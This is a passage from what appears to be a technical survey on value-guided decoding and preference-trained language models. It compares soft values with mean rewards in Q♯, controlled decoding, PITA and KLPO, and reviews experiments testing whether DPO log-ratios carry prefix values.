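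V(s) = β log( 1 − p(s) + p(s) exp(1/β) )

To collect data, the current guided model generates the beginning of a response, and the reference model completes it from a random point. The outcome is used to label the prefixes after that point. The guided model generates the beginning because the network will later have to score prefixes from that model.

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with controlled decoding (CD), which guides the same reference model using the mean reward from each prefix. Both methods used small value networks. The 1-billion-parameter network for Q♯ could guide models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response and the KL divergence from the reference model.

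| Model and benchmark | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯, which uses the soft value, is slightly more accurate than CD, which uses the mean reward, and has less than half the KL divergence. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, both methods need only p(s), the probability of success from prefix s, and differ mainly in how they use it. CD multiplies a token's probability by exp(p/β), while Q♯ multiplies it by 1 − p + p exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, if one token leads to success 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, CD favors the first by a factor of 20 and Q♯ by 1.5. If the success rates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent,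 CD favors the first by a factor of only 1.09 and Q♯ by 9.6. CD therefore changes the model's probabilities most where the model would probably succeed anyway, which helps explain its larger divergence.

Zhou and colleagues prove that using the mean can also lead to the wrong branch. In their example, one branch always earns a reward of 0.1, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The second branch has the lower mean, 0.05, but at β = 0.1 its soft value is 0.70. In the limit as β goes to zero, CD always takes the first branch, while the optimal model always takes the second.

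### Values learned from preferences

PITA needs only comparisons between responses. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logit of a preference probability, with logit(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ). Let y₀ be the response that the reference model gives if it continues from s by always choosing the likeliest token. Then

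V(s) = r(y₀) + β log E_ref[ exp( logit P(y ≻ y₀)/β ) | s ]

This is the usual definition of V(s) with r(y₀) subtracted inside the average and added back outside. When a decoder chooses the next token, it compares each candidate's continuations to the same y₀, so the unknown r(y₀) cancels.

In practice, PITA trains a network with cross-entropy to predict the mean preference P(y ≻ y₀) from each prefix, then applies the logit to that mean instead of learning the average in this formula. The two methods can give very different values. Suppose one continuation in ten beats y₀ with probability 0.99 and the others beat it with probability 0.5. The mean preference is 0.549, whose logit is 0.20, but at β = 1 the soft value exceeds r(y₀) by log 10.8, or 2.38.

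With Llama 3 8B, PITA raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1 to 77.1 percent. Q♯ reached 78.4 percent with the true rewards, but only 67.2 percent with a reward model fitted to the preference data. The comparison supports learning guidance directly from preferences. However, Bobbili and colleagues found that the fitted reward model was sensitive to the amount of training data, so a better one might narrow the gap. PITA's KL divergence from the reference model was 6.15, compared with 2.65 for Q♯. Bobbili and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of feedback. PITA's divergence is also close to CD's 6.39 on the same model and benchmark, as one would expect from a method that learns a mean.

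Another experiment tested path-finding in a "star graph", in which several branches leave a central node and only one leads to the goal. A GPT-2 model trained on next-token prediction chose a branch almost at random and was right 20 percent of the time with five branches. PITA raised this to 99.7 percent, CD to 98.6 and Q♯ to 97.0. The form of the value hardly matters here, because a path almost always reaches the goal if its first step is right and never does otherwise. DPO scored zero because it lowered the probability of the correct paths along with the incorrect ones.

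### Fitting the normalizer out

Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) avoids estimating V(x) beforehand. It begins with the same kind of squared error as A\*-PO, but treats the value as an unknown constant c for each prompt and chooses the c that minimizes the average error. For a reward on the complete response, the solution is

c = E_ref[ r | x ] + β KL( π_ref(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x) )

The reference model here is the older checkpoint that generated the data. With this c, the average error is the variance of the difference between r(y) and β times the response's log-ratio. The error is zero only if that difference is the same for every response, in which case π_θ is the optimal model and c equals V(x). In the two-token example with β = 1, c starts at the mean reward of 1.242, when π_θ equals the reference model, and reaches V(x) = 1.504 when training has converged.

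For complete responses, fitting c still requires at least two responses to the same prompt, or a separate prediction. With only one response, fitting c removes the entire error and leaves no training signal. Zhang therefore develops a version for single tokens, which replaces the reward with the ordinary advantage A(s,a), the change in the mean reward when token a is added. Advantages average to zero under the reference model, so the constant is β times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Zhang shows how to compute the gradient from one finished response per prompt, without a value network.

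The simplification changes the target. For each token, the target is

π_tok(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( A(s,a)/β ) / n(s), where n(s) = E_ref[ exp( A(s,a)/β ) | s ]

Along a response the advantages sum to r(y) minus the mean reward at the prompt, so multiplying the token targets gives

Π_t π_tok(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(y) − E_ref[r|x])/β ) / Π_t n(s_t)

As with the token-level product of several models, this is the response-level optimum only if the product of the normalizers is the same for every response. In the example, n(A) = (3 + 1/3)/2 = 5/3 and n(B) = 1, so responses that begin with A get only three fifths of the weight they should have relative to the others. This is why weighting tokens by the mean reward gave A a probability of 3/7 instead of 5/9.

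Replacing A(s,a) with the soft advantage V(sa) − V(s) removes the problem. The average of exp( (V(sa) − V(s))/β ) over the reference model's next tokens is Z(s)/Z(s), so every normalizer is one and the token targets multiply to the optimum. But this requires V at every prefix, which the outcome of a single response doesn't provide. KLPO's token-level version avoids estimating soft values by training toward a model other than the optimum. Zhang's paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much this difference matters in practice.

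### Estimating the combined value directly

For several rewards, the sampling estimate needs no separately aligned models and no divergence correction. One scores each sampled continuation with every reward, takes the weighted sum r_w, and computes

V̂_w(s) = β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp( r_w(sz_i)/β ) )

In the example with two opposed rewards, continuation c after A has exp(r) of 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second, and d has 1 and 9. With equal weights, r_w is log 3 for both continuations, so a single sample gives the exact value V_w(A) = log 3 ≈ 1.099. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, exp(r_w) is 1.73 for c and 5.20 for d, and the log of their average gives V_w(A) = 1.242. Changing the weights requires no new samples if each reward has been stored separately.

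When the rewards conflict, their high and low scores partly cancel in r_w, which makes direct estimation easier. Conflict also makes the divergence correction larger, so this is where adding separate values is least accurate. Direct estimation is therefore especially attractive in these cases, but it still fails if good compromises between the rewards are rare under the reference model and β is small.

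The learned correction requires a network for every pair of rewards, whereas direct estimation requires only one score per reward for each continuation. Estimating C(s) from token normalizers doesn't require the rewards, but it does require running every aligned model at every token of every continuation. Direct estimation runs only the reference model and then scores the finished text, which usually takes less compute than generating it. Its main disadvantage is that it requires access to the rewards. Someone who has only the aligned models could instead use the models' weighted log-ratios on complete responses, which are accurate to the extent that the models are optimal.

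Learning these estimates would make them usable at every token. Q♯ could be extended to predict the joint distribution of all the rewards from a prefix, which would give V_w(s) for every weighting and every β. Predicting each reward's distribution separately is not enough. After A, each reward in the example is log 9 or 0 with equal probability whether the two rewards agree or conflict, but with equal weights V_w(A) is 1.609 if they agree and 1.099 if they conflict. This difference is the divergence correction. However, the joint distribution can be large, because ten right-or-wrong rewards have 1,024 possible combinations.

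Recent methods handle changing weights differently. *Merge and Guide* averages the parameters of several value models according to the user's weights, so decoding needs only one value model. This saves time and memory. However, to the extent that the merged model reproduces the weighted sum of the separate predictions, it also omits the correction. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one value function per reward and chooses new weights at each decoding step, in a game that favors whichever reward is doing worst. Its value functions predict expected rewards, so it has the same limitation as CD.

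Another option is to train one model that takes the weighting as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contrasts this with training a separate model for each weighting, which takes more compute as the number of weightings grows. The standard objective for the single model is its average reward across weightings, but this paper trains with an adversarial distribution of weightings. If the objective includes a KL penalty and training succeeds, the model's next-token probabilities already contain the ratios Z_w(sa)/Z_w(s) for each weighting, so the decoder needs no value estimate.

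## Experiments on whether log-ratios carry prefix values

A preference-trained model may make a separate value network unnecessary. In theory, β times the sum of its log-ratios from the prompt x to a prefix s equals V(s) − V(x). This sum is always an exact soft value for the model's own implicit reward, so experiments can only test whether it is also the value for the reward developers wanted. Most do so indirectly, by using the sums to find errors, guide a search or train another model.

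### Wrong tokens and wider beams

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000, and the company offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position, and computed the log-ratio of every token. The log-ratios changed little except at the two errors. Two more posts gave similar results.

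If training had fixed only the total for each summary, the low scores could have fallen anywhere, for example on the last token. The result is therefore some evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly. It is weaker evidence about values, because a false salary is already an error when the model writes it. A model that penalized contradictions of the post and ignored what might follow would give the same pattern. A harder test would use a token that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to errors later. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

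Another experiment used beam search on 256 prompts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with those people had preferred in the dataset. Keeping five partial responses, or beams, raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers.

Searching for likelier summaries under the DPO model helped, which suggests that likelihood under that model is related to preferences. But the search maximizes r(y) + β log π_ref(y), so the gain could come from the reference model's term. Karan and Du's power sampling improved answers by favoring likely text from models with no preference training. Running beam search on the reference model as well would show how much of the gain depends on the log-ratios.

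Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline beyond five beams as over-optimization of a learned reward. This interpretation fits the theory, but the decline could have other causes. Wide beams can find repetitive text in which every token is nearly certain, and common implementations divide a response's score by its length, which favors longer text.

The gain also didn't clearly carry over when Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on large instruction-tuned models without outside guidance. They suggest that the models' implicit rewards didn't match the preferences of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

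### Steering large models with small ones

Zhou and colleagues used better controls in their main experiments, which tested weak-to-strong search. They generated preferences from a known reward function so they could later score responses with the same function. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on these preferences with DPO, then used its log-ratios to steer four models with between 774 million and 8 billion parameters.

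The search kept four partial responses at a time and sampled four continuations of five tokens from each. For comparison, best-of-16 sampling drew 16 complete responses and chose the one with the highest log-ratio sum. Both methods used the same small models, so the difference between them comes from scoring unfinished text.

On summarization, weak-to-strong search beat best-of-16 by a wide margin and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. On positive movie reviews, only proxy tuning, at the best of five strengths, did better than the search. If the partial sums had been unrelated to the known reward, the search would have discarded good openings as often as bad ones and probably lost to best-of-16.

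Keeping one partial response and sampling 16 continuations of it worked best for reviews, while keeping eight and sampling two continuations of each worked better for summaries. Keeping alternatives is less useful when the values are accurate, so the partial sums were probably less reliable for summaries. Shorter chunks helped on reviews, but an intermediate length was best for summaries. Noisy values could explain this too, although shorter chunks also mean choosing more often, which moves the text further from what the large model would normally write.

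In a separate test on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, log-ratios between Zephyr, an existing 7-billion-parameter DPO model, and its untuned version steered much stronger models. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4 to 37.9 percent for Llama 3 70B Instruct and from 16.0 to 20.1 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Zephyr's own win rate was only about 10 percent, so its log-ratios can improve a stronger model's output.

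### Grading the steps of a solution

Yuan and colleagues used log-ratios to grade the steps of mathematical solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. To choose among solutions to a new problem, they scored each by its worst step. Averaged over three generating models and choices among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, the version trained with DPO chose a correct solution 50.4 percent of the time. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations from it, reached 47.8 percent and used far more compute. Training the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help, giving 50.1 percent.

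However, choosing among finished solutions is a weak test of prefix values. A single solution from the generating models was right 39.1 percent of the time on average. Scoring solutions by the original Llama model's log-probabilities, with no reference model and no training on these labels, raised accuracy to 45.8 percent, which is more than half of the gain. Omitting the reference model from the DPO version's scores also reduced accuracy little or not at all, even though the log-probability of a prefix is a different quantity from its log-ratio.

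Two of the trained scorers were also worse than the original model at solving problems themselves. The original model solved 45.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, the DPO version 25.8 percent, and a version trained with cross-entropy 28.6 percent. A version trained with another loss, KTO, improved slightly to 46.6 percent but was the worst at choosing solutions. A model that is optimal for correctness can't be less accurate than its reference, so the DPO version is not optimal.

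The soft-value identity quantifies this failure. The tuned model's chance of a correct answer equals the reference model's chance multiplied by the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's correct responses, where r̂ is the implicit reward. If both accuracies come from ordinary sampling, the average pooled over all problems is 25.8/45.2 = 0.57 for correct responses and 74.2/54.8 = 1.35 for wrong ones. Wrong responses as a group therefore have the higher soft value, even though the model is good at choosing correct solutions from a sample.

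These results are compatible if a few wrong responses have very high implicit rewards. At Yuan and colleagues' β of 0.05, such a response could be too rare to appear among 64 samples but still dominate the values of the prefixes that lead to it.

### Log-ratios as training rewards

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) presents PRIME, a method that uses log-ratios to train another model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the procedure. The model being trained generates several responses to each prompt, and a program checks the answers. PRIME keeps the prompts with both right and wrong responses, updates a separate scoring model on those outcomes, and adds the scoring model's token-level rewards to the reward for a correct answer.

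Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME raised the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 percent over the model before reinforcement learning, but this gain includes the effect of the ordinary outcome reward. Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO using only outcome rewards on five mathematics benchmarks. PRIME's average was higher with two Qwen3 models (15.2 versus 14.5 and 34.4 versus 33.5) and lower with two Llama 3.2 models (3.9 versus 4.2 and 9.2 versus 9.8).

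Even a large gain would be little evidence about prefix values if the algorithm credits each token with the undiscounted sum of log-ratios from that token to the end. This sum, multiplied by β, is the implicit reward of the complete response minus the value of the prefix before the token. That value doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. The expected update therefore depends on the total implicit reward, however the scoring model divides it among the tokens.

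*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. It justifies the step rewards by showing that their sum fits the Bradley–Terry model of preferences between whole trajectories. That argument doesn't determine how the reward is divided among steps, just as it doesn't for tokens. The sum itself can also fail when the environment is unpredictable. In the earlier example of a tool that returns a reward of log 9 or 0 at random, the agent has no choice to make, so its log-ratio is zero in both cases and the sum of log-ratios can't represent the difference in reward.

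### Accuracy before the end of a response

Gao and colleagues tested intermediate steps more directly by comparing DPO log-ratios with their own prefix-trained log-ratios on two tasks. The first was choosing the best of several complete solutions, and the second was finding errors in solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark. The table gives average accuracy for the first task and average F1 score for the second.

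| Model | Choosing solutions, DPO | Choosing solutions, prefix-trained | Finding errors, DPO | Finding errors, prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

Prefix training improved the choice of complete solutions by at most 1.8 points, but it improved error-finding by 3.2 to 11.3 points. Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy method, which also trains only on complete responses, scored about the same as DPO at finding errors. These results are what one would expect if training on complete responses gets each response's total roughly right but divides it poorly within the response. However, the ProcessBench solutions had a different format from the training data, so some of the gap may come from sensitivity to format.

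In prefix training, giving more weight to late prefixes made the model better at choosing among complete solutions but worse at finding errors. Giving more weight to early prefixes had the opposite effect. A model can therefore get better at judging finished responses while its values for earlier prefixes get worse.

Gao and colleagues also compared the prefix-trained scores with whether a model's completions succeeded. They cut solutions at random points, added each of the five most likely next tokens, and had the model complete each of the resulting 2,500 prefixes once. The prefix score predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change in score from adding one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

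The second result doesn't show that the token scores are wrong. With 2,500 samples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. A single right-or-wrong outcome is so noisy that even perfect token values would give a correlation of only 0.02 if the choice among likely tokens typically changed the chance of success by one percentage point. Testing effects this small would require many continuations of each prefix.

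### Dependence on surface wording

Razin and colleagues asked why log-ratios often rank new responses less accurately than explicit reward models. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying one added linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same preferences and loss, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score.

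| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

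The log-ratios did much worse when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. In a smaller experiment, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original wordings, and the explicit models were also perfect on paraphrases. The log-ratios were right on only about 2 percent of the paraphrases. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so training had reversed the preference for the new wordings.

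Razin and colleagues analyze the training updates to explain how this can happen. Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from other tokens that could appear in the same place, including "sure". Lowering "no" can likewise raise the probability of its synonyms. Explicit models are less vulnerable because paraphrases tend to have similar internal representations. In a simplified case with fixed representations and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that log-ratios never do better than chance on pairs of tokens absent from the training data.

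Another experiment tested whether log-ratios do worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. It used the task of recognizing Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Log-ratios classified 99.3 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for explicit models, even though the same language models could not generate any valid cycles. Additional experiments ruled out the reference model and the use of intermediate representations as explanations for the log-ratios' worse performance.

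The identity between partial sums and soft values holds for any model, so these results don't refute it. In the experiment on agreement, the partial sums are still exact soft values, but for a reward that favors agreement in four wordings and disagreement in others. The results count against the assumption that training finds the optimal model for people's preferences.

Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, but errors on new wordings can also reverse the order of prefix values. Suppose that β = 1 and that the true reward is 1 for every continuation of opening A and 0 for every continuation of opening B. The training data contain one wording after each opening, and the reference model uses that wording 10 percent of the time. If the implicit reward is right for those two wordings and reversed for the rest, it ranks all the training pairs correctly. But it gives A a value of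 log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16 and B a value of log(0.1 + 0.9e) = 0.93, when the true values are 1 and 0.

### Two kinds of error in a product

A product of preference-trained models has these errors in addition to the missing divergence correction. Let e_i(s) be the error in model i's implicit value of prefix s. The value that the token-level product uses for candidate token a is then

V_w(sa) + C(sa) + Σ_i w_i e_i(sa)

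up to a constant that is the same for every token. The correction C is never negative, but the training errors can have either sign, so they can add to it or cancel it. An exact correction computed from the trained models would give the optimum for their combined implicit rewards, which need not be the optimum for the rewards that developers wanted.

The two-token example with opposed models and β = 1 shows how this can mislead an experiment. The optimum begins with A with probability 3/7, but the token-level product of perfectly trained models gives A probability 5/9. If a training error makes both models choose A with probability 3/7 but leaves their choices after A and B unchanged, the uncorrected product is exactly optimal by accident. Applying the models' own correction, a factor of 0.6 for A, lowers the probability of A to 9/29, or 0.31. The average combined reward rises from 1.263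 to 1.297 because B has the higher reward, but the score after the KL penalty falls from 1.253 to 1.223. An experiment that measured only the final reward would rank the corrected sampler higher, even though it is further from the optimum.

To separate the errors when the reward functions are known, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one could sample many continuations of each prefix s from the reference model and estimate each V_i(s) and V_w(s) directly. Comparing the estimates of V_i with the trained models' log-ratios at the same prefixes would give the training errors, and subtracting V_w from the weighted sum of the V_i would give the divergence correction.
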